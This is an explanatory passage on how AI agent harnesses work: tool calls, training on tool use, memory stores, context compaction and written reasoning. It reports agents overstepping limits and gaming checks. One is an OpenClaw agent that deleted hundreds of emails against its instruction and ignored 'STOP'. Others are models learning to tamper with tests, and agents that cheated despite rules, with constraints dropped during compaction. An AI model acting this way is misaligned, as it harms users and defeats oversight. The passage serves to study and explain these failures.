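This is still only text. The harness finds it in the output, looks up the function with that name and passes it the arguments. Willison suggests that a harness might find it with a regular expression, a pattern used to search text. Each family of models has its own text layout, with special markers for the list of tools, the start of a call and the end of a message. Educated Guesswork prints the raw text sent to several models, and for some of them the text ends with the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The model then continues from there, as a base model continues any unfinished document.

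The output can be malformed, for instance if the model writes "three" where the tool needs a number. One remedy is constrained decoding. Before each draw, the software removes every token that would break the required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the network gives "three" a probability of 0.6, "3" 0.3 and "4" 0.1. With "three" removed, "3" has 0.75 and "4" has 0.25. The output is now certain to be a number, though it may be the wrong one. Codex uses a formal grammar to constrain one version of its file-editing format in this way.

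Other harnesses repair or reject the text after the model writes it. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, converts the string "42" into the number 42, because its developers had seen open models write numbers as strings. Pi, a small coding harness, doesn't run any tool call from a reply that hit the length limit. Software can sometimes patch the cut-off arguments so that they look valid, but a truncated command may do something different from the full one.

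When a call fails, the harness usually puts the error message into the context as the result. Barbaste and colleagues include a 90-line example harness whose editing tool replaces text only if it occurs exactly once in the file. If `count > 3` also appeared in the shop's delivery rules, the tool would return an error with the number of matches. The harness can't fix this, but the model can by quoting a longer stretch of the file in its next call. Many people watching would say that the agent noticed its mistake.

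The model's only information about a tool comes from the context and from what it learned about similar tools in training. Educated Guesswork's `read_temperature` tool was not connected to a thermometer and always returned 25, which the model reported as the current temperature. In one run, the model filled in "living room" as the location, although the user had not named a room. In others, it generated a question about which room the user meant.

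Tool descriptions can also cause behaviour that looks like the agent's own caution. OpenCode's description of its editing tool states that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that enforces this and found none. If an OpenCode agent always reads a file before editing it, the untrue statement in its context may be the reason.

A sub-agent is another loop that the main agent starts with a tool call. In the shop example, the model might request a sub-agent to find every other place where the code applies a discount. The harness builds a new context, runs the loop on it, and returns the sub-agent's findings to the main context as the result of the call. Codex can give the new loop the full history or only the last few turns. The main agent and its sub-agents may all use the same weights, in which case they are the same function called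 on different texts. Barbaste and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic engineers that systems of several agents use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

### Training on tool use

The loop works much better with some models than with others. Educated Guesswork describes a test in which Mistral Small, a model with roughly 20 billion weights, had one tool that read the temperature and another that turned on the heating. The harness described both tools at every call. When the request told the model to "use the right tool to turn on the heat", it did so. When the request only asked it to turn on the heat if the room was cold, the model read the temperature, then wrote that it could not control physical devices and offered advice about thermostats. Educated Guesswork warns that results vary from run to run, but the harness and the tools were the same both times, so the failure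 came from how the model handled the wording. Educated Guesswork expects that a better model would not need to be reminded to use the tool.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed one way to train a model to call tools, using only a handful of demonstrations for each tool. For example, in the sentence "The 35 shops sold 1,400 coats, an average of 40 each," the model proposes a calculator call just before "40", and software runs the call and inserts the result. The call stays in the text if its result lowers the loss on the words that follow by more than a set margin, compared with either making no call or making the call without seeing its result. The model then trains on the text with these calls included, so people don't have to mark where a calculator would help. The other tools in *Toolformer* included a search engine, a translation system and a calendar.

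Developers now also train models on transcripts of whole jobs, with the tool calls and their results in place. The usual practice is to compute the loss only on the words the model is supposed to write, since it has no need to learn to produce the test program's output. Reinforcement learning goes further by having the model do the jobs itself. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the discount test, and two end with the test passing. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. A simple form of the training rule changes the weights in the direction

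Σ (R − 0.25) × ∇ log p(yₜ | cₜ)

where R is the reward for the attempt, ∇ stands for the direction in weight space that most increases what follows it, and the sum covers all the text the model wrote in all eight attempts. Text from a passing attempt gets a weight of 0.75, which makes it more likely in future, and text from a failing attempt gets −0.25, which makes it less likely. The results of tool calls appear only inside cₜ, as something the model responds to.

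The rule rewards every step of a successful attempt equally, whether or not the step helped. Over thousands of tasks, helpful steps will appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones. The model can therefore learn to read a file before editing it without any developer specifying that it should. It can also learn to tamper with the test if the reward depends only on passing. The choice of which file to open can be rewarded too, because it affects everything the model sees afterwards.

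Changes in Codex's standing instructions may suggest that skills are moving from the harness into the weights. The instructions for GPT-5.2 included rules against fixing unrelated bugs and against committing changes (recording them in the project's history) unless the user asked. The instructions for GPT-5.6 contain neither rule. Barbaste and colleagues think the models have internalised such norms, which is plausible, but the developers may also have changed their minds. Mistral changed its mind about its coding agent, Vibe, which once had a rule against committing and now gets instructions on how to commit.

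Educated Guesswork argues that models learn to use tools in general and are not trained on any specific tool. This explains why a model can use `read_temperature`, a tool that its author had just made up. The claim is less true of coding tools. In OpenCode, most models edit files with a tool that replaces one string with another, but OpenAI's GPT models instead get a tool modelled on the one in Codex. Hermes adds reminders to use tools when it runs GPT, Gemini and several other model families, but not Claude. Its developers based such differences on failures they had seen in particular models. These adjustments suggest that tool-use habits come partly from the model and not entirely from the harness.

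### From WebGPT to current harnesses

In 2021, OpenAI built *WebGPT* by training a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The model learned from contractors' demonstrations of browsing and their comparisons between answers, so even in this early system, some of the skill was in the weights.

*ReAct* (2022) added written thoughts to the loop, mostly through prompting. It expanded the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. At each step the model can act, for instance by searching or opening a cupboard in a text game, or write a sentence of reasoning. A thought changes the context c but not the world w. The prompt contained a few examples in which people had written down their thoughts next to their actions. The paper suggested that reinforcement learning might improve the results further.

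*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation. It reports that performance in tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, improved because the examples in the prompt closely resembled the new problem, not because thoughts were interleaved with actions. Changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could affect the results. This is a good reason to doubt that the thoughts caused the improvement in those prompts. It isn't evidence against the loop itself, and it applies less to models that have since learned to use tools in training and no longer need worked examples in the prompt.

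Auto-GPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, made the idea widely known. The user gave the agent a name, a role and a main objective with up to five sub-goals. The program then called GPT-4 repeatedly to divide the objective into smaller tasks and carry them out, with tools for browsing the web and handling files. It could run without anyone approving a new prompt at each step, but it often got stuck repeating itself. All of its objectives came from what the user typed or from GPT-4's elaboration of it.

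Early harnesses described their tools in the prompt, with no guarantee that they could parse the output. In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its programming interface. Developers could then send tool schemas in a field separate from the prompt and get tool calls back in another, from models trained to produce them. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in 2024, standardised how harnesses communicate with the programs that offer tools. For example, an MCP server for a calendar sends the harness a list of what it can do. The harness presents these functions to the model as ordinary tools, so the model doesn't have to handle the protocol itself. Eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support MCP.

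*A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) compares the same model in four current open-source harnesses and describes the results as "four completely different agents". All four harnesses nevertheless share a core that can read, edit and run code. Hermes and OpenClaw add a personal-assistant layer that connects to chat services, keeps personal memories and can start the agent on a schedule. The details of when each loop ends come from Barbaste and colleagues, who examined versions from July 2026.

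| Harness | What stands out | When the loop ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | Minimal core, with most features left to extensions | When the model makes no tool call; no limit on rounds |
| OpenCode | One server shared by several user interfaces | When the model makes no tool call; asks the user after three identical calls in a row |
| Hermes | Saves reusable skills for later jobs | When the model replies without a tool call, unless a check sends it back; 90 rounds by default |
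| OpenClaw | More than 30 chat channels | When the session ends |

Pi is close to the pseudocode. *The irrational effectiveness of the Pi harness* lists its four default tools, which read, write and edit files and run shell commands. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) found more variety among 13 open-source coding agents, some of them research systems. Seven used a plain ReAct loop as their main structure, and 11 combined more than one kind of loop. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of stages with no feedback between them. At the other extreme, Moatless Tools uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several possible sequences of edits, scores the outcomes and goes back to the promising ones. It compares alternatives before settling on one, but ordinary code organises the comparison.

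### Why the loop looks purposeful

An agent can work on one fault for three hours without the model having to remember the task between calls, because in the basic loop the harness sends the task again at every call. Codex only adds to the end of its context, so the words "fix it" are present in all five calls of the shop example and would be present in all two hundred calls of a longer job. In long jobs, the harness may eventually replace the early text with a summary, which usually restates the task.

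Feedback from the environment adds to the effect. Suppose a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without feedback, it completes the whole job about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If every mistake produces an error message and the model gets one more try with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job about 90%. The model is no more likely to get a step right on any one try, but the agent can now take a different route when the first one fails, as people commonly expect of something with a goal. The calculation assumes that every mistake is visible and that the second try is independent of the first. Often neither assumption holds. For example, a wrong fix that passes the test produces no error message, so the agent doesn't correct it.

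Some harnesses also keep the model working when it tries to stop. If an agent in Hermes has changed code and tries to finish without running a new check, the harness starts another round instead of accepting the final answer. OpenHands, another open-source agent, can have a second model judge each finished run and prompt the first one again if the work falls short. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes developers who build such outer loops around whole coding agents. A queue holds the tasks, and when the agent stops, the outer program may continue the session, start a fresh one or pass the task to another machine. Work on the task then continues past the point where the model alone would have declared it finished. A harness can also start work on a timer, so an assistant can seem to show initiative when it begins at seven in the morning without anyone asking.

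All of this depends on somebody having stated a task, which suggests an experiment in which the line that states it is deleted. Deleting that line may not remove every objective from the context. If the developer's request is deleted before the first call, the standing instructions remain, and they contain objectives of their own. Codex's instructions for GPT-5.2, for example, told the model to fix problems at the root cause. With those instructions and a folder that contains a failing test, an agent might look for something to repair. Deleting the request after the second call would change even less, because the context would still contain "expected 27, got 30" and the faulty function. A model that is good at working out what kind of document it is continuing could infer the task from them. If it completed the repair, that would show only that the context still implied the task.

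A stricter version would remove the request, the goal-like instructions and the half-finished work, then put the agent in many different folders where it could do several things. The agent might ask what the user wants. That would fit the view that the goal had been in the context all along, although training can also produce a habit of asking. If the agent kept making checks pass in one unrelated folder after another, the cause would have to be something in the weights, and we would need further tests to tell an internal goal from a habit. We can't predict which of these would happen by reading the harness, because the line `output = call_model(context)` is the same in every case.

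## How memory stores carry text between steps

The model's weights stay fixed while an agent works, so information from earlier steps is available only if the harness puts it back into the context. For a short job, the harness can send the whole transcript with every call. But a long job's transcript outgrows the context window, and a new job starts with an empty transcript. Developers handle both problems by storing text and choosing which parts of it to send.

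| Stored text | Who writes it | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Running transcript | The user, the model and the tools | At every call, until the harness shortens it |
| Plan or notes file | Usually the model, sometimes the user | When the harness inserts it or the model opens the file |
| Summary | A model, at the harness's request | At every call, until a newer summary replaces it |
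| Searchable store, which outlasts the session | The model or the harness | When a search returns part of it |

Some research systems store memories in forms other than text. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes latent memory, which keeps compressed activations, and parametric memory, which writes experience into the weights of a separate memory module. Text has the advantage that people can read and correct it.

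### Making room in a full context

The easiest way to free space is to remove old tool outputs. A coding agent may have opened a 2,000-line file forty turns ago and needed only three lines, but the model still receives the whole file at every call. The harness can keep the record of the call and replace the result with a short placeholder, called a stub. Anthropic calls this tool-result clearing. The agent can reread the file if necessary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the harness keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and clears the older output if that frees at least 20,000 tokens.

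Summarising also shortens the user's messages and the model's own words, which stubs leave unchanged. The harness prompts a model, usually the same one, to summarise the work so far, then discards the old messages and continues from the summary. This is what "context compaction" usually means. Salle and colleagues report that harnesses typically trigger it when the context window is 90–95% full.

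Both methods change text early in the context, so the server can't reuse the cached keys and values for anything after the change. That is a reason to free a lot of space at once instead of a little at every turn.

Fan and colleagues combine the two methods in a staged algorithm. After every turn, their harness does the following:

1. It adds the model's latest reasoning, tool call and result to the history.
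2. If the model has asked for an old output back, it copies that output in from an external store.
3. It protects the opening (the system prompt and the original task) and a window of recent turns, at least two. Everything in between is the middle.
4. If the history has reached a soft threshold, 60% of the usable window, it moves bulky tool outputs from the middle to the external store and leaves stubs.
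5. If the history is still at or above a hard threshold, 85%, it folds the oldest events of the middle into a running summary.

Suppose the window holds 32,000 tokens, all usable, the opening takes 2,000, and every turn adds 3,000 tokens of tool output. Ignoring the model's own words, the context has 2,000 + 3,000n tokens after n turns, so without compaction the window is full after ten turns. The soft threshold is 0.6 × 32,000 = 19,200 tokens. The context has 17,000 tokens after turn five and 20,000 after turn six, so compaction starts after turn six. The recent window can take up 30% of the total, or 9,600 tokens, which is enough for three turns. The harness therefore leaves turns four to six as they are and replaces the three older outputs with stubs of 50 tokens each:

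2,000 + (3 × 50) + (3 × 3,000) = 11,150 tokens

After turn nine the context is back to 20,150 tokens, and replacing three more outputs with stubs reduces it to 11,300. At this rate, the agent could work for hundreds of turns without a summary. Real contexts fill up faster because the model's own text stays in them. If the model wrote 500 tokens per turn, the recent window would have room for only two turns, and the context would pass the hard threshold of 27,200 tokens at turn 36 even if stubs replaced all the older outputs.

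The instructions for the summary include headings for the user's goal, the files touched, the progress made, pending work, errors, the current state and the next step. The model is told to preserve the goal "precisely". When the goal survives compaction, it is partly because an engineer gave it a heading. There is no heading for things the agent must not do. This harness keeps the opening word for word, so a rule in the original task is safe, but a rule that a user added later could end up in the middle and survive only if the summary includes it.

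### Searching a store by similarity

A store that has grown for months is too large to send, so the harness has to search it. When it saves a note, an embedding model converts the text into a vector, much as a language model's first layer converts tokens. When a new request arrives, the harness converts that too, compares it with every stored vector, and pastes the text of the closest notes into the context. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

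cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If each vector has only two numbers, a request at (3, 4) and a note about pricing rules at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A note about the shop's logo at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the request. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes retrieval as the historically dominant approach and reports growing interest in systems that compose a new memory for each occasion.

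The best-known scoring rule comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which used ChatGPT to run the characters in a small simulated town. Each character has a memory stream, a list of observations with the times at which they were made and last retrieved. The software ranks them by

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the memory was last retrieved, so it falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is the model's rating of the memory from 1 to 10, with "cleaning up the room" at 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" at 8. Relevance is the memory's cosine similarity to the current situation. The software rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds the three with equal weight, and puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt.

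Suppose Isabella, who works at the town's café, has only three memories in her stream, and someone asks her about a party. The hours, ratings and similarities in the table are invented.

| Memory | Hours | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella and Maria are planning a party | 24 | 6 | 0.8 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.00 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |
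| Isabella is setting out the pastries | 12 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.51 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.71 |

The party ranks first although it is the oldest memory, and the refrigerator ranks second only because it is recent. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this score. None of the score's three parts measures whether a memory is true.

The town's software also had the model write "reflections". Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, the software gave the model the latest 100 records and asked which questions they could be used to answer. It then retrieved memories for each question, asked the model for general insights, and stored the insights in the stream. Without reflections, a character called Klaus, asked which acquaintance to spend an hour with, chose a dormitory neighbour he often saw but only in passing. With them,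 he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. This apparent self-knowledge came from a sentence about Klaus that the model had written earlier and the software had retrieved.

### Memory that the model edits

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) gives the model tools for managing its own context. The design is based on paging, which operating systems use to move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its disk. Here the context window serves as the fast memory and external databases serve as the disk. The context contains fixed instructions, a small block of key facts that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages.

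When the context reaches about 70% of the window, the harness inserts a warning so that the model can save whatever it considers important. With the 8,192-token window that GPT-4 had then, the warning comes at around 5,700 tokens. When the window is full, the harness removes a batch of old messages, for instance half a window's worth, and updates a summary at the head of the message queue. The removed messages stay in a database that the model can search.

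In an example conversation from *MemGPT*, the user mentions a boyfriend and the model saves "Boyfriend named James". When the user later mentions a breakup, the model changes the note to "Ex-boyfriend named James". MemGPT has since become the Letta platform, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists several newer systems that build on the same analogy.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used stored text as a substitute for training. Its agents attempted tasks in the text game AlfWorld. In one version, if an agent kept repeating the same action with the same result, or took more than 30 actions, the software stopped the attempt and prompted a model to explain what had gone wrong. It then stored the explanation, reset the game, and started again with up to three of these explanations in the context. A common failure was an agent that acted for many steps as if it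 were holding an object it had never picked up. Reflexion eliminated almost all of these cases. Later attempts went better even though the agent's weights never changed, so the improvement depended on keeping the stored text.

Current coding agents often store memories in ordinary files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory file for its coding agent, Claude Code. Users write CLAUDE.md files with instructions such as coding standards, and the model writes "auto memory" notes about things like build commands and the user's corrections. The harness loads both at the start of every session, though only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory. The one-line note about the shop's pricing rules would be auto memory. The harness doesn't need similarity scores to select these files, because it loads them whatever the task is.

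### Why a stored plan looks like a lasting intention

*Generative Agents* gives an example of behaviour without a stored plan. Given Klaus's background and the time of day, the model had him eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. Each lunch was plausible at that time. When the software had the model write a schedule first and kept it in the memory stream, Klaus ate once, worked on a paper at 1:00 and took a walk at 3:00. The later calls were consistent because they all had the same schedule in their context.

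The stored plan in Fan and colleagues' harness does the same for coding. Reminders tell the model to write the plan before it acts and to keep one item marked as in progress. In the shop's repair, the list might show "find the faulty comparison" as completed and "correct it" as in progress. A model that has learned how people work through lists will very likely produce the correction next, and it needs no record of having written the plan. A different model could take over at turn 20, even if compaction had by then removed the tool outputs that led to the plan.

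The stored text persists between calls, and the model reads it again at every call and continues it consistently. To an observer, this looks like an agent that made up its mind and stuck to it. An intention can also come from outside the model and spread among characters. In the simulated town, the researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. She then invited guests and decorated the café, and five characters turned up at the right time.

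This shows that an agent can persist without an internal goal, but it doesn't show that agents have none. The model still has to write and interpret the plan, and training shapes how it does both. Someone could test how much the written plan contributes by changing it between turns, say from "correct the comparison" to "rename the variables". An agent guided only by its plan would rename the variables. If it returned to the comparison, the cause could be an internal goal or the developer's request, which is still in the context.

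### When a summary drops a constraint

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in the account Willison reproduces, "it lost my original instruction". The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

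Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had removed "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files beforehand and might have missed some. The loss of an instruction during compaction also can't explain why the agent kept going after Yue typed "STOP OPENCLAW". A message has no effect until the harness puts it into the context, so the harness could also be at fault.

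In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based a 100-session experiment on the incident. An agent reviewed an inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. The agent deleted emails in none of the sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). When the researchers restated the instruction just after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. A summary can cause harm by changing the task as well as by omitting the rule. In one session, it redefined the job as deleting promotional emails and spam.

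We can see in the transcript that the text the model was continuing had changed. This explains the agent's behaviour more simply than the idea that it had wanted to clear the inbox all along and waited for its chance, which we might suspect if we saw only the behaviour.

Losses also add up over a long job. Salle and colleagues studied agents that had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints, but on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary starts from the previous one, so a rule that has dropped out rarely returns. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51. The cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not start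 it. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model already breaking a rule may instead be less likely to restate it.

Estimates of how often summaries keep constraints vary widely. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. They lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A finished feature is visible in the files, but an instruction to leave a folder alone may exist only in the conversation. Wang and colleagues' compactors kept 17% of constraints on average. Their count excludes requirements that define the task, most of their compactors were smaller open models, and they inserted the constraints into long stretches of unrelated text. But the artificial setting doesn't fully explain the low figure, because no compactor kept more than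 29% of the constraints from real GitHub issues.

To preserve constraints, Wang and colleagues store them separately from the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a list, which the harness attaches to the compacted context. With this method, more than 90% of constraints survived. The model can still ignore text in its context, and Anthropic warns that Claude treats its memory files as context, not as enforced configuration. To block an action regardless of what the model writes, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is code that the harness runs before a tool call. A hook that refuses deletions without approval would work even if every summary omitted the rule.

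Wrong notes cause the opposite problem by persisting when they shouldn't. Suppose a session ends with the note "the discount applies to orders of more than three items", copied from the faulty code before the repair. Every later session may load it, and an agent that trusts it could change the correct code back. The agent would seem to hold a stubborn false belief, although the fault is one line in a file. MemGPT corrected its note about James only because the user mentioned the breakup. Reflexion has a similar weakness. As Shinn and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on the model's ability to judge its own attempts, and a mistaken diagnosis goes into the next context just as a correct one does.

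### Whether notes can be part of a mind

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. They imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything down. He always carries his notebook, finds what he needs in it easily and trusts what it says. On the same reasoning, a plan file could be part of an agent's memory, and the agent, if it has a mind, could have a lasting intention that its weights don't contain.

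In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) turn the conditions into engineering requirements, starting with speed. A model takes about a second for one step of reasoning. A lookup takes about 0.1 milliseconds when the store runs inside the agent's own program with a small embedding model next to it, and about 312 milliseconds when the store and embedding service are across a network. If memory may use at most a tenth of the running time, the agent can make roughly 950 local lookups per step but less than one over the network. They conclude that the fast store is eligible to be working memory and that the slow one is a service the agent consults.

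Agents can underuse a memory store even when it is fast. In Khan and Lipizzi's own tests, agents saved up to 17 items in a fast store but searched it only once per run, and that search returned at most eight items. The facts they missed were in the store. So the loop also has to make sure that the agent searches the store and acts on the result. By this standard, the plan in Fan and colleagues' harness is a better candidate for part of the agent's memory than the saved tool outputs. The model receives the plan before every turn, but it sees the outputs again only if it asks for them, which it rarely does.

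The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a resource closely coupled to a cognitive process isn't necessarily part of it, because the resource might only supply input. Khan and Lipizzi accept that no measurement of speed or reliability could refute this objection. They claim only that a fast store can play the same role as the context window, which researchers already call working memory. A critic can reply that the context window is also only input.

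The answer matters for only some questions about goals. If a plan reliably guides the whole agent, harness included, for three hours, that is good evidence that the agent has a lasting aim. But the plan makes it harder to tell whether training put an objective into the network, because another model with the same notes might do the same things. An agent also differs from Otto in that its notes can supply the goal, whereas Otto has already decided to go to the museum when he looks up its address in his notebook.

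## Written reasoning and where it comes from

A plan file carries text from one call to the next. A model's own text can also help it within a single call if it writes intermediate steps before its answer. Researchers call these steps written reasoning, or chain of thought. They fill much of an agent's log and are the main reason it reads like a record of someone thinking. How much a reader can learn about the model from them depends on what they contribute to the answer and why the model writes them.

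### Why writing steps helps

A transformer can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a token. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a network with 96 layers performs 96 steps. A longer context gives each step more material to process but doesn't add steps. To perform more, the network has to produce a token, which the next pass takes in at the bottom layer and can build on. A 96-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 96,000 layers in sequence.

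The token also stores a result. The key-value cache keeps activations from earlier tokens, but information in it can only move up through the layers. If a result first appears in the top layer, the bottom layers can use it at the next token only if it is in the text. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, so a model may need many tokens to pass on a complicated result.

Suppose five cards lie in the order A B C D E, and a model has to work out their order after three instructions.

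| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cards, and swap the third and fourth | B A D C E |
| Move the first card to third place | A D B C E |
| Swap the second and third cards, and swap the last two | A B D E C |

A model that writes the order after each instruction only has to apply one instruction at a time to the last order it wrote, while a model that answers at once has to combine all three inside its layers. The second model can save rounds by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, but longer lists still need more rounds. The sequence also matters, because carrying out the second instruction before the first would give C B D A E instead of A D B C E. If the instructions were for turning a dial by various amounts, the sequence would not matter and the network could add up all the turns in parallel.

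He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on problems like the one with the cards. Each instruction was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right 1.67% of the time. Models that wrote the running result after every instruction were always right, on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Models that wrote a result only after every second instruction, or less often, also did no better than guessing. Without written results, two-layer models could follow about 8 instructions, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110.

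### What transformers can compute with and without steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of steps. If n is the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before answering, their main result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens, where n is the length of the input. It includes every problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. Every problem in CoT(t(n)) can in turn be solved by a Turing machine with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. So a transformer can do at least one step of ordinary computation for each token it writes, and it can use the written text as memory.

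| Written tokens | What transformers can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve | Not the card problem for lists of every length |
| About log n (10 for an input of 1,000 tokens) | At most problems that need about log n cells of memory | Not whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| About n | All problems that involve updating one of a fixed number of states, and possibly some harder ones | The card problem for lists of every length |
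| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

The negative results in the table assume that certain classes of problems differ, which is widely believed but unproven. The positive results assume slightly idealised versions of attention and of the step that rescales vectors between layers. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them.

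In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for basic arithmetic and equations. A transformer of limited depth can't give the answers directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, but a transformer of constant size can solve the same problems by writing out the derivation in common mathematical notation. It can also handle dynamic programming, which solves a problem by first solving smaller versions of it. In their experiments, transformers always failed to predict the answers directly but learned to solve the problems step by step when given enough worked examples.

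Nobody knows how much ordinary mathematics a transformer could do without written steps, but He and colleagues tested four open reasoning models. They let each model write its steps, then replaced the steps with filler and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest with harder problems. Without their steps, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most.

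Confusion from strange text does not seem to explain the filler's effect. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning also produces strange text, but it changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing everything. With only the first half of its reasoning on AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the problems correctly, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. The models seem to get the final answer mostly by reading off what the steps have already produced.

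Software can also combine several attempts. In majority voting, it samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick the right one. Software can also apply tree search to partial solutions, as Moatless Tools does with code edits. Neither method can replace written steps on problems like the card problem. The proof by He and colleagues covers any fixed number of passes, so on a long enough list, a vote among 16 immediate answers would still be no better than a guess.

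### Two tokens that start the reasoning

If steps help this much, a model's score depends heavily on whether it starts writing them. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that two tokens can make the difference. They noticed that half of the correct answers from Olmo-3-7B, the smaller base model in the Olmo 3 family, began with a full stop and a paragraph break. Only 14% of its wrong answers did. To test whether the opening mattered, they separated it from the rest:

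p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Here x is the problem, c is the opening tokens, and y is everything that follows. Normally the model generates both c and y. The researchers supplied c and let the model write y, without changing any weights.

Software chose the opening without looking at any correct answers. It collected 20 openings that the model was already fairly likely to produce, then sampled 16 solutions to each of 30 practice problems with each opening. It picked the opening whose final answers agreed most, measured by entropy, which is 0 bits if all 16 answers are the same and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. For Olmo-3-7B, it picked a full stop and paragraph break followed by "Okay". The answers' average entropy was 0.44 bits with this opening, against 1.46 with no fixed opening.

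With these two tokens, the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the cue raised the base model's score from 12% to 23%. For Qwen3-14B, the cue was "Alright" and a comma, which raised its MATH-500 score from 72% to 87%.

Longer responses alone don't seem to explain the cue's effect. Olmo's average response grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700 with the cue, but some other openings produced responses roughly twice as long as the cue's and scored lower than no cue at all. When Wang and colleagues cut every response at the same length, responses with the cue scored higher at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more. They also tried ten random openings, which all produced longer responses than no cue and scored between 27% and 47%. The paragraph break with no fixed text after it scored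 77%, because the model usually continued with a good opening by itself.

In another test, the researchers varied which paragraph of the response began with "Okay". Accuracy was about 70% when it was the first or second paragraph and between 23% and 30% when it was the third to sixth, compared with 38% with no cue. By the third paragraph, the response had apparently already become another kind of document.

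### How "chicken" became a cue for reasoning

The cue may get its effect from Olmo's training data. Olmo-3-7B is a base model, but its midtraining text includes reasoning examples generated by other models, and 83% of these examples begin with "Okay". The experiment therefore can't show that a model trained only on ordinary human writing would respond to the same cue.

A correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the effect, so Wang and colleagues changed the data. They took a version of Olmo-3-7B from before midtraining and trained it on 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the usual amount. In one run they left the text as it was, and in a second they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". The runs were otherwise identical, including the order of the documents.

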